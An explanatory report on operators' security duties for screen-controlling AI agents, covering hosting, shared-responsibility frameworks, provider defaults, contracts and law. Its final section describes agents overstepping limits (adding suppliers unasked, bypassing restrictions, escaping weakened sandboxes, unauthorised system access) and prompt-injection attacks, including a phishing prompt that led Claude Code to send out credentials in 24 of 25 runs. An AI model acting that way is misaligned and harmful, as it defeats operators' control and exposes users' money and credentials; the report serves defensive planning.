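# Security responsibilities of operators who deploy screen-controlling AI agents in sandboxes

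## How a screen-controlling agent is deployed and who runs each part

A screen-controlling agent is an AI model, together with the software around it, that operates a computer through the screen, mouse and keyboard. The software sends the model a picture of the screen, the model replies with a click or some typing, and the software carries out the reply and takes another picture. Vendors sell this as "computer use", and Microsoft promotes it with the line "If a person can use the app, the agent can too." It appeals mostly to organisations with old or closed software. Programs normally exchange data through an API (application programming interface), a set of commands that one program offers to others, but much business software has no API and can be operated only through the screen.

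In a hypothetical but typical accounts office, a clerk opens each supplier's PDF invoice, checks it against the order in a web portal, and types the payment into a twenty-year-old desktop program that has no API. The office would like an agent to do this instead. Microsoft publishes a similar sample task for Copilot Studio, its product for building agents, in which the agent opens a PDF invoice, copies the data into a web form and submits the form without asking anyone. Microsoft also reports that Graebel, an employee relocation firm, has an agent in use that reads emailed requests, checks them against business rules, and then operates the firm's own platform, which lacked API support, through its screens. This account comes from the vendor and gives no error rate.

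### One turn of the agent loop

The accounts office is the operator, the organisation that builds or configures the agent and deploys it. In the main developer products, the operator also supplies a program that connects the model to the machine.

Suppose the payment program is open and the next step is to press its "New payment" button. The operator's program sends the model the task and a screenshot, and the model returns a short piece of structured data. In an example from *Computer use tool*, Anthropic's developer documentation for its Claude models, the data consists of an action, left_click, and a coordinate, [512, 742], which means 512 pixels from the left edge of the screenshot and 742 from the top. The operator's program clicks at that spot on the real machine and sends back a new screenshot, which the model uses to make its next request. Anthropic calls this repetition the agent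 loop. It runs until the model answers in plain text without requesting anything or the program reaches a limit the operator has set. Anthropic's sample code stops after 10 rounds and OpenAI's after 20.

The model never connects to the machine. It produces requests, and the operator's code does everything else. OpenAI warns developers that a request arrives with the status "completed" before the operator's code has carried it out. The status means only that the model has finished writing the request.

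Google's version shows most clearly how much the operator's code contributes. Google's *Computer use* explains that Gemini models give positions on a 1000 by 1000 grid, whatever the screen size, and the operator's code converts them to pixels. A request to click at (450, 120) becomes pixel (648, 108) on a 1440 by 900 screen. If the code skips the conversion, the click lands on something else, which in a payment form could be the wrong supplier. Anthropic, whose models work in screenshot pixels, lists missing scaling as the likely cause when clicks are consistently off in one direction.

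One reply can also contain several requests, for instance to click in the amount field, type a figure and take a screenshot. The program runs them in order and should stop at the first one that fails, because the later ones depend on the earlier ones. If the click failed and the program continued, it might type the figure into whatever field had the cursor.

The operator's code executes every action, so it can refuse an action or hold it until a person approves it. Without these checks, the code will carry out every action the model outputs.

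### The four roles

The provider is the company that trains the model and serves it over an API, which in the cases above is Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. The provider receives the screenshots because the model has to process them. Anthropic states that a session's screenshots, inputs and files stay in the operator's environment and that it handles the images only as part of each API call, under its ordinary retention rules for API data.

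The sandbox host runs the machine that the agent controls. A sandbox is an isolated computing environment meant to limit what the agent can reach or damage. The operator may host the sandbox itself or have another firm do it.

An end user is anyone who gives the agent a task or whose data and accounts the agent accesses. In the accounts office, the end users are the clerk who tells the agent to start on the morning's invoices and the suppliers, whose bank details appear on the screen.

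Suppliers also matter because they write some of what the model reads. Prompt injection is text or an image containing instructions that the operator did not intend the model to follow. For example, a PDF might include an instruction in small print to pay a different bank account. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude sometimes follows commands it finds in content such as webpages and images, even when they conflict with the operator's instructions. The office cannot solve this by keeping outside documents away from the agent, because the agent's job is to read them.

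### Three places to put the machine

The machine is usually a virtual machine or a container. A virtual machine is a complete computer imitated in software, with its own operating system, and several can share one physical server. A container is lighter. It gives programs their own files and network settings but shares the core of the host machine's operating system, so it generally provides weaker isolation. Google tells developers to use either one.

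An operator can run the machine itself. Anthropic and Google each offer a free starter kit built on Docker, a common container system. Anthropic's kit contains a virtual display, a small Linux desktop, applications such as Firefox and LibreOffice, and the agent loop. Having everything in one container is convenient for a first trial, but the loop program needs an API key to call the model, so the key is presumably in the same container as the desktop the model controls. If the accounts office's payment program runs only on Windows, the office could not use the kit as it stands. It would have to set up a Windows machine and keep it updated and isolated without the provider's help.

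Other firms rent out ready-made desktops by the session. OpenAI's *Computer Use Agents in Daytona Sandboxes* (2026) describes an example using Daytona, a company that provides Linux desktops in its cloud. The task was to fill in a conference registration form with five groups of fields, using the GPT-5.4 model and a limit of 50 turns. The agent loop ran on the developer's side, in a notebook (a document of runnable code), while the clicking and typing took place on Daytona's desktop. The developer kept both API keys, one for OpenAI and one for Daytona. A short adapter turned each of the model's requests into the matching Daytona command, so the model had no direct connection to Daytona.

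That adapter controls which of the model's requests are carried out. Daytona's desktop does not support middle-button clicks or sideways scrolling, so the adapter ignores such requests and logs a warning. The model would have to infer from the next screenshot that nothing had happened. An operator could block requests it considers dangerous in the same way.

OpenAI also lists E2B, which rents out desktops, and Browserbase, which rents out browsers. Renting saves the operator the work of building the machine, but it brings in another company with its own data policy. The session also needs a time limit and a proper shutdown, even when a run crashes. For the accounts office, a rented browser would handle the supplier portal well. The payment program would be harder to run on a rented machine because it would need the right operating system and a connection back to the office.

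The third arrangement is a pool of machines that a vendor manages. Microsoft's Windows 365 for Agents, for example, provides virtual Windows desktops called Cloud PCs. According to Microsoft's *Windows 365 for Agents* (2026), the machines run in Microsoft's cloud subscription, while the customer's administrators manage them through Intune, the same console they use for staff laptops. An agent checks out a Cloud PC for a task, then returns it for the next agent to use. A person can take over the session at any point, for example to enter a password, and then hand it back.

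In the architecture Microsoft described during the preview, a program called the orchestrator claims a virtual machine from the pool and sends it commands such as click or type. A relay carries the commands, and a small client on the machine executes them. The model still reaches the machine only through other software, but Microsoft's product supplies the orchestrator when an operator builds its agent in Copilot Studio. The operator writes instructions in ordinary language and picks a model. The preview offered models from OpenAI and Anthropic, so a single click could involve three companies: OpenAI or Anthropic as model provider, Microsoft as sandbox host, and the customer as operator.

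A customer who uses a managed pool is still responsible for part of its security. For Windows 365 in general, Microsoft secures the cloud infrastructure, and the customer configures security within it. Managed pools also have practical limits. Microsoft's *Use Cloud PC pool for computer use runs (preview)* describes the Copilot Studio pools as running Windows 11 on Microsoft's own hosted network. The accounts office could probably install its payment program there, but if the program keeps its records on a server in the office, someone would have to set up a connection to that server.

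OpenAI also offers a browser that it hosts itself, through a separate product called the Agents API. OpenAI is then both the provider and the sandbox host.

### Clicks, page elements and scripts

The requests themselves come in different forms, and the form decides how much the operator's program can tell about an action before running it.

A model that uses structured mouse and keyboard actions chooses from a fixed list. OpenAI's computer tool has nine actions, including click, drag, scroll and type, and Anthropic's has 17, including one that enlarges part of the screen so the model can read small print. These actions work on any program a person can see, including the old payment program, and each request is short and easy to log. The drawback is that a coordinate alone doesn't identify what the model is clicking. The point (512, 742) could be "Cancel" or "Pay now", depending on what the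 screen shows at that moment.

Browser tools give the model a page's contents as well as a picture of it. With Anthropic's *Browser use tool*, the operator's program can send the page's accessibility tree, the structured description that browsers also provide to screen readers. Each element in the tree has a label and a reference, so a search button might appear as button "Search" with the reference ref_4, and the model can then request a click on ref_4. This request still works after a layout change that would make a coordinate wrong, and the program can look up which element it refers to. Reading the tree also often costs less than reading a screenshot. However, the approach works only inside the browser, and some pages draw their contents as a plain image with no useful elements in the tree, so the model has to use coordinates. As with the desktop tool, everything runs in the operator's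 environment.

The model can also write a script. The operator's program gives it a single tool that accepts code. The code is typically Python with PyAutoGUI, which moves the mouse and presses keys, or JavaScript with Playwright, which controls a browser. One script can contain many actions, with loops and conditions, such as "for each unpaid invoice on this list, open it and copy the total". For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI recommends scripts to developers who call its API directly, and keeps the computer tool as a supported alternative. Its other samples, for GPT-6.2 models, use structured actions and browser tools, so the recommendation covers only GPT-6 Astra when called directly through the API.

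Scripts are faster and more flexible than the other forms, but they are also the hardest to supervise. Unlike a click request, which can only produce a click, a Python script can do whatever Python can do on that machine, which may include reading files or opening network connections that never show up on the screen. OpenAI leaves it to the operator's execution service to impose limits and apply permission rules.

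### From the 2024 beta to the current versions

Anthropic opened its computer use beta in October 2024 with an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic's *Computer use (beta)* calls the tool computer_20241022, a name that includes the date. As now, the developer had to run each request and return the result. Much of the advice was also the same as today's, including a dedicated virtual machine or container, an allowlist of web domains (with all others blocked) and human confirmation of consequential steps.

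Microsoft entered the field through its business software. In April, Visual Studio Magazine (2025) reported that Copilot Studio was taking applications for early access to computer use, and in November 2025 Microsoft presented Windows 365 for Agents. Both moved from preview to general release in 2026. Lazrek (2026) announced the release of computer use in Copilot Studio on 13 May, and Microsoft dates the release of Windows 365 for Agents to the week of 1 June.

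Anthropic meanwhile revised its tool in versions named by date, from January 2025, November 2025 and August 2026. On Anthropic's own API, the August version no longer needs a beta flag, and it is the only one of these versions that the Claude 5.5 models accept. An operator that wants the newer models therefore has to rework its loop. Anthropic notes that older integrations may read only the first request in a reply, and that a loop which does so will fail on its next call. Any check that looked only at the first request would also have to be changed to cover every request.

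### What the invoice agent must see, reach and change

The accounts office can now write down what its agent needs, system by system.

| System | What the agent must see | What the machine must reach | What the agent must change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incoming invoices | Supplier, invoice number, amount, bank details | The folder where the PDFs arrive | Nothing, or a mark that an invoice is done |
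| Supplier portal | The order and its delivery status | One website, behind a login | Nothing |
| Payment program | The entry form and earlier payments | The program and the database behind it | A new payment entry |

The table lists less than an ordinary office computer allows. A clerk's account probably opens the staff mailbox, the shared drives and most of the web, and it may let the clerk edit a supplier's bank details as well as enter payments in the payment program. An agent working under that account has the same access, and so does anyone who manages to slip an instruction into an invoice.

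Least privilege means giving an account or program only the access its task needs. Microsoft recommends it for the Windows account the agent uses. For the accounts office, it would mean a separate login that can read one folder, view orders on one website and create payments, but cannot approve payments or change supplier records. This requires a payment program that can set these permissions separately, and a twenty-year-old program may not.

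## Which security duties fall to the operator

Cloud computing already divides security work between supplier and customer under the shared responsibility model. The supplier secures what it runs, such as the buildings, the servers and the software that keeps customers apart, while the customer secures what it puts there, including its data, user accounts and settings. The customer's share of the work depends on what it rents. Under infrastructure as a service (IaaS), it rents bare machines and looks after everything on them. Under platform as a service (PaaS), the supplier also provides a ready-made base for building applications, and under software as a service (SaaS), it runs the finished application too.

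According to SiliconANGLE's *Beyond shared responsibility* (2026), early customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, often believed that it would safeguard any data they stored there. An operator could make a similar mistake by assuming that the company that trained an agent's model also oversees what the model does.

Microsoft has extended its shared responsibility model for cloud services to AI by dividing an AI product into the platform that runs the AI model, the application that connects the AI model to data and other systems, and the way people use the product. Under this model, whoever performs a task is generally responsible for its security, although a provider may offer some controls as settings for the customer. Microsoft's *Describe the shared responsibility model* lists the provider's usual responsibilities as the physical infrastructure, the environment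 that hosts the AI model, and platform-level safety controls. Microsoft advises customers to start with SaaS, which leaves them the least to design and secure.

An accounts office that calls a model through an API is closest to the PaaS case, and it is responsible for securing the agent loop, the machine and the logins.

### When the customer's software makes its own choices

Microsoft's rule works well for ordinary software because the customer who configures a program largely determines what it does. A payroll program, for example, pays the people on its list. If it pays the wrong person, either someone entered bad data or the program has a bug, and an investigator can usually tell which.

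With an agent, the party that performs an action may not be the party that chose it. If small print in a supplier's PDF diverts a payment, the office's own code types in the new account number under the office's login, so under Microsoft's rule the office is responsible for the action. But a model that the office cannot inspect chose the action, and whoever wrote the PDF supplied the instruction. Microsoft's page does not mention agents, and its advice on the usage layer is mostly about people, such as teaching staff how AI applications differ from other software.

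CoSAI's *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026) deals with this problem more directly. CoSAI, the Coalition for Secure AI, is an industry project under the standards body OASIS. It wants exactly one accountable party for each component of an AI system, and it works through a case in which a prompt injection makes a customer-service chatbot reveal personal data from a connected database. CoSAI divides the accountability as follows:

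- The model provider answers for the model's susceptibility to injection and for documenting known weaknesses.
- The platform provider answers for isolation that limits how far the damage spreads.
- The application developer answers for input checks and for the access controls that should have kept the chatbot away from the data.
- The deploying organisation answers for classifying the data, deciding what the chatbot may access, and having a plan for incidents.

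An accounts office that writes its own agent loop and runs its own machine fills every role on that list except model provider. If it rented a desktop instead, the rental firm would be responsible for isolation.

CoSAI also assigns responsibility for the condition of the inputs that reach the model. Its list does not include screenshots, and the nearest entry is retrieved documents. The customer is responsible for those under IaaS, the customer and supplier share responsibility under PaaS, and the application developer is responsible under SaaS. If screenshots are treated the same way, an office that builds its own agent is at least partly responsible for a poisoned invoice.

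CoSAI's framework is not entirely consistent. Its summary matrix has a customer row and a provider row for each layer, and the provider row always reads "provider-managed", even where the customer row gives the customer full accountability. The worked case and the detailed role tables are more useful to an operator than the matrix.

CoSAI assigns accountability according to how independently an agent acts, using a scale adapted from self-driving cars. The scale runs from L0, where the system only supplies information, to L5, where it makes decisions across several areas and people review them afterwards. At L0 and L1, a person starts every action, and the end user or organisation is accountable for it. At L2 and L3, people approve plans or supervise the work, and accountability for the agent's behaviour shifts to the application developer. At L4 and L5, the developer shares that accountability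 with the firm that supplies the agent platform, while the organisation remains accountable for setting the boundaries.

This shift may do little to reduce the accounts office's accountability. If the office wrote the agent, going from L1 to L3 moves accountability from the clerk to the office's developers. If it used Copilot Studio and let the agent run unattended, Microsoft would share accountability under CoSAI's scheme, but CoSAI cannot make Microsoft accept this. CoSAI recommends that organisations write such accountability into their contracts at L5.

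The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, is stricter. Its *Agent Shared Security and Safety Responsibility Model (Agent 3SRM)* (2026) introduces an "Agent Owner" who bears "ultimate, non-delegable accountability for all agent actions". A post on Microsoft's community blog likewise tells organisations to retain legal responsibility for every action an agent performs. This view is compatible with the less strict one if the owner answers to outsiders and then holds its technology suppliers responsible for their share. For example, a vendor whose payment went to a thief will complain to the owner's accounts office and probably has no contract with the model provider.

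CoSAI noted in May 2026 that AWS had published no shared responsibility model for AI. AWS's earlier *AI Security Scoping Matrix* ranks projects by how much of the model and its data the customer owns. *The Agentic AI Security Scoping Matrix*, also from AWS, ranks agents by agency (what the system is able and allowed to do) and autonomy (how far it acts without a person). It lists the controls each rank needs but does not divide them between AWS and the customer.

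The invoice agent could fall into any of AWS's four scopes:

| AWS scope | What the invoice agent would do | A control AWS adds for identity |
|---|---|---|
| 1. No agency | Compare invoices with orders and report mismatches | Read-only access |
| 2. Prescribed agency | Prepare each payment and wait for the clerk to agree | Verifying who the approver is |
| 3. Supervised agency | Enter the morning's payments once the clerk starts it | A separate login check for the agent |
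| 4. Full agency | Start by itself whenever an invoice arrives | Continuous checks on the agent's identity |

If the office moved from the second row to the fourth, it would take on more security work even with the same model, provider and machine, because a person would no longer look at each payment. In ordinary cloud computing, the customer's share of the security work depends mainly on what it rents, but here it also depends on how much the customer lets the software do alone.

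### Who holds each duty

Who holds many of the remaining duties depends on the hosting arrangement. For the developer products, OpenAI says, "Your application owns the session, permissions, and cleanup." Google Cloud's *Computer Use model and tool* likewise leaves the secure environment, site restrictions and logs to the developer. For a managed pool, the main document is Microsoft's security overview of Windows 365 for Agents. "Unsettled" in the table means that neither these documents nor CoSAI's framework clearly assigns the duty.

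| Duty | Operator runs the machine | Rented desktop | Microsoft's managed pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model training | Provider, per Anthropic | Provider, per CoSAI | Model provider, per CoSAI |
| Injection detection | Provider scans; with Google the operator must switch it on | The same, because the operator makes the same call to the model | Unsettled |
| Machine | Operator, per Anthropic | Rental firm runs it; operator sets a time limit and closes it, per OpenAI. Software updates unsettled | Microsoft runs and resets it; customer defines the image, region and size, per Microsoft |
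| Network | Operator, per OpenAI | Operator, using the rental firm's network rules, per OpenAI | Customer can block agent accounts from resources, per Microsoft. General web filtering unsettled |
| Accounts | Operator, per OpenAI | Operator, per OpenAI | Microsoft supplies the type of account; customer assigns its access, per Microsoft |
| Executing actions | Operator's code, per Anthropic | Operator's code sends them and the rented desktop runs them, per OpenAI's Daytona example | Microsoft's orchestrator, per its preview documents |
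| Approval | Operator asks the end user, per Google Cloud | Operator asks the end user, per Google Cloud | Platform supplies the mechanism; customer sets the rules, per CoSAI |
| Logs | Operator, per Google Cloud | Operator for its own loop, per Google Cloud. Rental firm's logs unsettled | Microsoft records activity, per Microsoft; customer decides on retention, per CoSAI |
| Data storage | Operator for its own copies; provider for what the API receives, per OpenAI | As at left, plus the rental firm under its own policy, per OpenAI | Microsoft resets the PC after each session, per Microsoft; customer governs its data, per CoSAI |
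| Informing end users | Operator, per Anthropic | Operator, per Anthropic | Unsettled |
| Lawful use | Operator, per CoSAI | Operator, per CoSAI | Customer, per CoSAI |

The evidence is weakest for the rented desktops. It comes mostly from OpenAI, which can tell its own customers what to check but cannot make commitments on behalf of rental firms such as Daytona or E2B. An operator would have to ask the rental firm for any missing details, such as who updates the desktop's browser.

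The managed pool takes the most work off the operator. Microsoft gives each agent a user account separate from any person's, destroys the session's credentials at the end, and returns the PC to its starting state. Some of the protection is optional, though. Microsoft writes that its Defender security software "can run" on these machines, and the customer's administrators decide which agents may use a pool and which resources each agent may open. If they give the invoice agent a login that can edit supplier records, resetting the PC will not undo the agent's changes to those records.

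Microsoft's overview also does not list prompt injection detection among its protections. Defender looks for threats on the PC, so it may not catch a malicious instruction written in an invoice. Copilot Studio or the model behind it may well scan for injections, but a customer should ask which company does the scanning and whether it is turned on.

### What the providers switch on by default

Anthropic scans for prompt injections by default. Its classifiers, programs that sort content into categories, examine what the computer use tool returns, including screenshots. When they flag a possible injection, they steer the model to check that the instruction came from the user before acting on it. Operators can opt out by contacting Anthropic's support team. One reason Anthropic gives for doing so is that the agent runs without a person in the loop. For example, an invoice agent running overnight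 might stop to ask a question when nobody is there to answer.

Google scans screenshots only if the operator adds a setting to the request. According to Google, the service then checks each included screenshot for hidden instructions and blocks execution if it finds any. The shortest sample in Google's Gemini documentation omits the setting, while the fuller samples include it, so a developer who starts from the shortest one gets no screenshot scanning and no warning that it is off.

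Besides injection scanning, Google offers built-in safety categories in its Gemini models for proposed actions, including financial transactions, sending messages, changing sensitive data and accepting legal terms. Google's safety system can allow an action, require confirmation or block it, and the customer can disable some of the categories. Because Google checks actions but not screenshots by default, a comparison based on injection scanning alone would understate its default protections.

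OpenAI's API can return pending safety checks along with the model's requests, and the operator's application has to handle them. OpenAI's sample program stops when it receives a check, and OpenAI tells developers to add an approval step only when their application can handle the checks properly. Stopping is a cautious default, but developers who write their own loop have to implement it themselves.

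Google's Gemini documentation provides a short function for handling actions that require confirmation, but leaves the developer to add the step that asks the user. As printed, the function displays the explanation and returns "CONTINUE", with comments marking where the question should go. An operator who copied it unchanged would automatically approve every flagged action, and the program would then report to Google that a user had acknowledged the risk. The equivalent Google Cloud sample waits for someone to type yes or no.

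The default settings matter mainly because many operators will never change them. A small office that follows a quick-start guide gets whatever protection the provider chose. The defaults are weak evidence of how well each protection works, and Anthropic tells customers to keep their other precautions even with its classifiers running.

### Telling end users and obtaining consent

Anthropic instructs developers who build computer use into their products to inform end users of the relevant risks and obtain their consent before enabling it. Anthropic cannot easily do this itself because it does not know whether the end user is a clerk, a customer or a contractor.

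The instruction fits a software firm that sells an agent to the public. The firm can show customers a notice that the agent may make mistakes or follow instructions hidden in a webpage, and let them decline. The instruction fits the accounts office less well, because the clerk works for the office and may have little room to refuse. The suppliers never use the agent or see a notice, even though their bank details appear in the screenshots sent to the provider.

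A reasonable approach would treat these groups separately. The clerk needs to know what the agent can do under the office's name, which steps it may get wrong and how to stop it. The suppliers need to know that another company processes their details, which is partly a matter of data protection law and perhaps of the office's contracts with them. Anthropic's sentence does not cover the suppliers' case, and the clerk cannot consent for them by ticking a box on the screen.

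A user's consent to use the agent does not replace approval of individual actions. A clerk who agreed in March to use the agent has not agreed to a particular payment in October. Google Cloud requires the operator to ask the end user each time its safety system calls for confirmation.

### What documentation leaves to contract

OpenAI's statement that the application "owns" the session describes how the software works, not who pays if the agent sends €40,000 to the wrong account. CoSAI likewise says that its framework identifies the accountable party but leaves liability and compensation to law, contracts and an organisation's own policies.

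Google Cloud tells developers on a product page that its terms of service do not permit them to bypass requests for human confirmation. If the accounts office wrote code that answered "yes" to every request, it would weaken its own security and, according to Google, breach its agreement. The breach could hurt the office in a later dispute over a bad payment. According to the Gemini documentation, customers can disable some safety categories in advance, so the prohibition seems to concern ignoring a request once it has arrived. The office would still need to check which Google service its contract covers and what the current terms permit.

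Microsoft's *Use the computer use tool for agents (Preview)* covers Foundry, a different Microsoft product that works much like the other providers' APIs. Microsoft offers the tool without a service-level agreement (a promise about availability and quality) and does not recommend it for production work. Customers must also apply for access to the model. An operator that uses the preview for real payments anyway has little to rely on.

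To find out what compensation it could claim, the operator has to read its commercial agreement with each supplier. Software contracts commonly limit what the supplier will pay, often to a sum based on recent fees. Suppose the accounts office spends €200 a month on model calls and its contract limits the provider's liability to a year's fees. The office could recover at most €2,400, even if an error by the model plainly caused the €40,000 loss. Such a gap is possible because the fee depends on the number of model calls, while the loss depends on how much the account can pay out. The office should also look for any clause that requires it to cover the provider's losses if a third party sues.

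People outside the contract can still hold the operator responsible. CoSAI cites the case of Air Canada, whose chatbot gave a customer information that contradicted the airline's policy on bereavement fares. A Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible and ordered it to pay $812.02. Nobody had attacked the chatbot, and the case concerned what it said rather than what it did on a computer, so it is a limited guide to liability for a payment made by a hijacked agent. It does suggest that blaming the AI will be a poor defence when an operator's own customer brings a claim.

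### What the law and government guidance add

The EU AI Act calls an organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority a "deployer". Under Article 26, deployers of systems that the Act classes as high-risk must follow the provider's instructions for use, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor how it works, and, if it appears to present a serious risk, suspend it and inform the provider. They must also keep the system's logs, and employers must tell affected workers before using such a system at work.

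Whether Article 26 applies depends on what the agent is used for, not on whether it controls a screen. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes sorting job applications and assessing a person's creditworthiness, with exemptions for some narrow tasks, but it doesn't include paying supplier invoices. The accounts office would therefore probably fall outside Article 26, though the article would probably apply if the personnel department used the same agent to rank candidates.

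*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amending law took effect on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk duties. They now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that already fall under EU safety rules.

An operator might also be a provider, not just a deployer. Under the Act, an organisation is a provider if it develops an AI system and puts it into service under its own name, even for its own use. A deployer can also become a provider if it repurposes a general system for a high-risk use. A company that built its own recruitment agent on a general model could therefore face the longer list of duties for providers of high-risk systems, even though vendors use "provider" to mean the company that trains the model.

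Government guidance is mostly voluntary. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a general framework for managing AI risk, which CoSAI describes as setting out what an organisation should achieve but not who should do each part. In August 2025 NIST proposed adapting its catalogue of security controls to AI, with separate versions for organisations that use one agent and those that use several. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that developers may never fully eliminate prompt injection, and advised them to limit what a system can do when an attack succeeds. That advice is for whoever designs the system, and the operator is the designer when an agent is built on an API.

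### Is the division fair?

One objection is that providers have pushed this work onto the party least able to judge the model. The accounts office cannot inspect the model's training or run thousands of attacks against it, and may not notice when a new version behaves differently. Security Boulevard's *We Need a Shared Responsibility Model for AI* (2026) says that AI vendors frequently disclaim responsibility for real attacks by classing them as social engineering or user misuse. If a hidden instruction in an invoice counts as the user's mistake, the company that could train a more resistant model has less reason to do so.

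The vendors' safety advice gives this objection some support. Anthropic tells customers to isolate the model from sensitive data and actions, and Microsoft tells Foundry customers to use machines with no access to sensitive data. Paying invoices involves both sensitive data and sensitive actions, yet Microsoft promotes invoice processing as a use for Copilot Studio. Microsoft is not strictly contradicting itself, because Foundry and Copilot Studio are different products and Copilot Studio's computer use has left preview. But an operator who follows the advice exactly could not automate much of the work companies buy these agents to do.

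Only the operator knows the task, the data and the accounts. A provider can recognise from a screenshot that the model is about to make a payment, but it cannot tell whether the supplier really changed banks last week. Google's safety system can flag a financial transaction, but every run of an invoice agent ends in one, so the flag does not separate fraudulent payments from ordinary ones. The operator's clerk could tell them apart by telephoning the supplier.

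The operator can also do much of its share without understanding the model. AWS recommends fixed controls outside the agent that limit which tools, operations and data it can use, because an attacker cannot bypass them by manipulating the model. If the agent's login has no permission to edit supplier records, a hidden instruction to edit them fails even if the agent tries to follow it. To set this up, the office only needs to understand its payment program.

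This reply seems right for the machine, the network and the accounts, but it is weaker for the actions that the task requires. The invoice agent has to be able to create payments, and no permission setting can allow the correct ones while blocking those an attacker suggested. The office can limit payment amounts or have a person check the bank details, but the number of bad payments that reach those checks depends partly on how well the model resists injection. The office relies on the provider to train the model to resist injection and to be open about the results.

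The objection is therefore partly right about how duties are divided. Providers could reasonably do more of the work that only they can do, such as switching injection scanning on by default, supplying sample code that refuses when nobody has answered, and publishing attack results for each new model. Scanning can interrupt unattended work, as Anthropic acknowledges, and an operator with good reasons should be able to turn it off. With scanning on by default, operators who go without it would at least have chosen to, rather than never having learned that the setting existed.

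CoSAI says the minimum evidence a customer should obtain from a model provider includes red-team results, which are the findings of people hired to attack the system. A bank with a large contract may be able to insist on results for its own kind of task, but an accounts office paying €200 a month will probably have to rely on what the provider publishes.

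## How these agents are attacked and how they go wrong

Most attack results that providers publish concern prompt injection. It works because the model receives its task and screenshots in one input, and nothing in that input reliably separates instructions from information.

### Why text on the screen can act as an order

An ordinary payment program keeps instructions separate from data. It stores and prints whatever is entered in the supplier name field. If a supplier registered as "Delete All Records Ltd", the program would print that name on the payment slip without deleting any records.

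A language model has no such field. It combines the office's standing instructions, the clerk's request and the picture of the screen into one sequence, and bases its reply on all of it. Training makes the model more likely to follow the clerk than the invoice, but no code enforces this. In *RedTeamCUA*, Liao, Jones and colleagues (2025) trace prompt injection to this inability to tell trusted instructions from untrusted data.

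An agent needs to follow many on-screen instructions that don't come from the user, such as "Enter the date as DD/MM/YYYY" and "Click Next to continue", so telling the model to ignore all of them would not work. The model has to judge which instructions belong to its task, and an attacker tries to write one that seems to.

Cao, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *VPI-Bench*, measured how much it matters whether the attacker's task resembles the user's. They gave Gemini 2.5 Pro a browser and an inbox that contained malicious emails. The model attempted the attacker's task in 96.67% of cases when the user had asked for replies to the harmless emails, and in 16.67% when the user had asked only for a summary. Replying already involves writing and sending messages, so the attacker's task resembled what the user had asked for. An order to make a payment would presumably look just as normal to an agent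 that enters payments all day.

Malicious text that is in a webpage's code but never appears on the page can reach an agent that reads the code, but not one that works only from screenshots. Cao and colleagues therefore put their attacks in plain view, in pop-ups, chat messages and emails. They note that a person would usually spot these attacks, but they assume that nobody is watching, which would be true of an invoice agent running overnight.

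### Four sources of harm

The invoice agent can do damage even when nothing on the screen is hostile. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* sorts the risks of agents into misuse by users, misbehaviour by the model, and attacks from outside. It helps operators to split misbehaviour into mistakes and overstepping, because training a model to click more accurately won't stop it from deliberately bypassing a restriction.

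The PDF whose small print tells the agent to redirect a payment is an example of hostile content. A fraudulent invoice can also work without giving the agent any instructions. If it prints a fraudster's account number where the supplier's should be, an agent that copies the number has done what the clerk asked. Training against injection doesn't help here, and human clerks fall for the same trick.

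A hostile user might be a dishonest clerk who has the agent pay €900 to a friend. Models refuse some malicious requests, but this one looks the same as an honest request. Refusal rates also vary between models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, the testing report published with the model, states that the model refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of those compared. These coding and computer use tests did not include the extra safeguards that Anthropic applies in production. A deceived user means no harm but passes on instructions that a fraudster wrote.

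The model can also cause harm through its own mistakes, without an attacker. Anthropic warns that Claude sometimes assumes a step succeeded without checking, and that it can have trouble with dropdown lists and scrollbars. In the payment program, a click one row too low in a dropdown list selects the wrong supplier. If the agent presses "Save" and overlooks an error message, it may report 40 payments when the program has recorded 39. It could also press "Save" a second time because the screen was slow to change, so that the office pays a supplier twice.

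Google's *Gemini 2.5 Computer Use Model Card* (2025) lists similar failures, including clicking the wrong button, filling in the wrong form and taking an irreversible action. The model completed 69.0% of the tasks in Online-Mind2Web, a standard test of web agents, though Google has since moved computer use to newer models. The completion rate is a poor measure of harm, since an agent that gets stuck and gives up has usually damaged nothing. *OSGuard* (2026) comes closer to measuring harm from mistakes. It uses ordinary tasks with no attacker or malicious request, and checks whether the agent acts safely given what is on the screen at the time.

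An agent that oversteps its authority can appear diligent. Suppose the payment program rejects an invoice because the supplier is not on the approved list. A clerk would ask a manager, but an agent might open the supplier screen and add the supplier without asking. This can happen without an attack or a misplaced click. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, it noted an increase in "overly agentic behavior in computer-use settings", though not enough to affect its decision to release the model.

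Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases where Claude submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have, and worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. Anthropic says these cases had minimal real-world impact and treats them as much less severe than its earlier incidents, including those in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, where Claude models gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems.

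According to Anthropic, more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding ways around restrictions that nobody thought to write down. Training can apparently reduce this tendency. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports on a test in a deliberately weakened sandbox, where most tasks required the model to escape. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.1% for Mythos 5.2.

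### When the user passes on the attack

Anthropic tested the deceived-user case in an internal exercise in February 2026. A researcher sent an employee a phishing email that asked them to run a prompt in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The prompt looked like routine set-up instructions, but one step told Claude to open the file that held the employee's Amazon cloud credentials, encode the contents and send them to an outside address. The employee ran it. Anthropic reports that Claude sent out the credentials in 24 of 25 runs of the same prompt.

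Anthropic's model-level defences check for instructions that conflict with what the user wants. Here the user had supplied the instructions, so a classifier had nothing unusual to detect, and the same would have been true of the classifiers that Anthropic runs on computer use screenshots. Anthropic remarks that a human contractor given the same script would have done the same thing. Network rules that blocked the outgoing message would have stopped the theft, as would keeping the credentials file out of the agent's reach.

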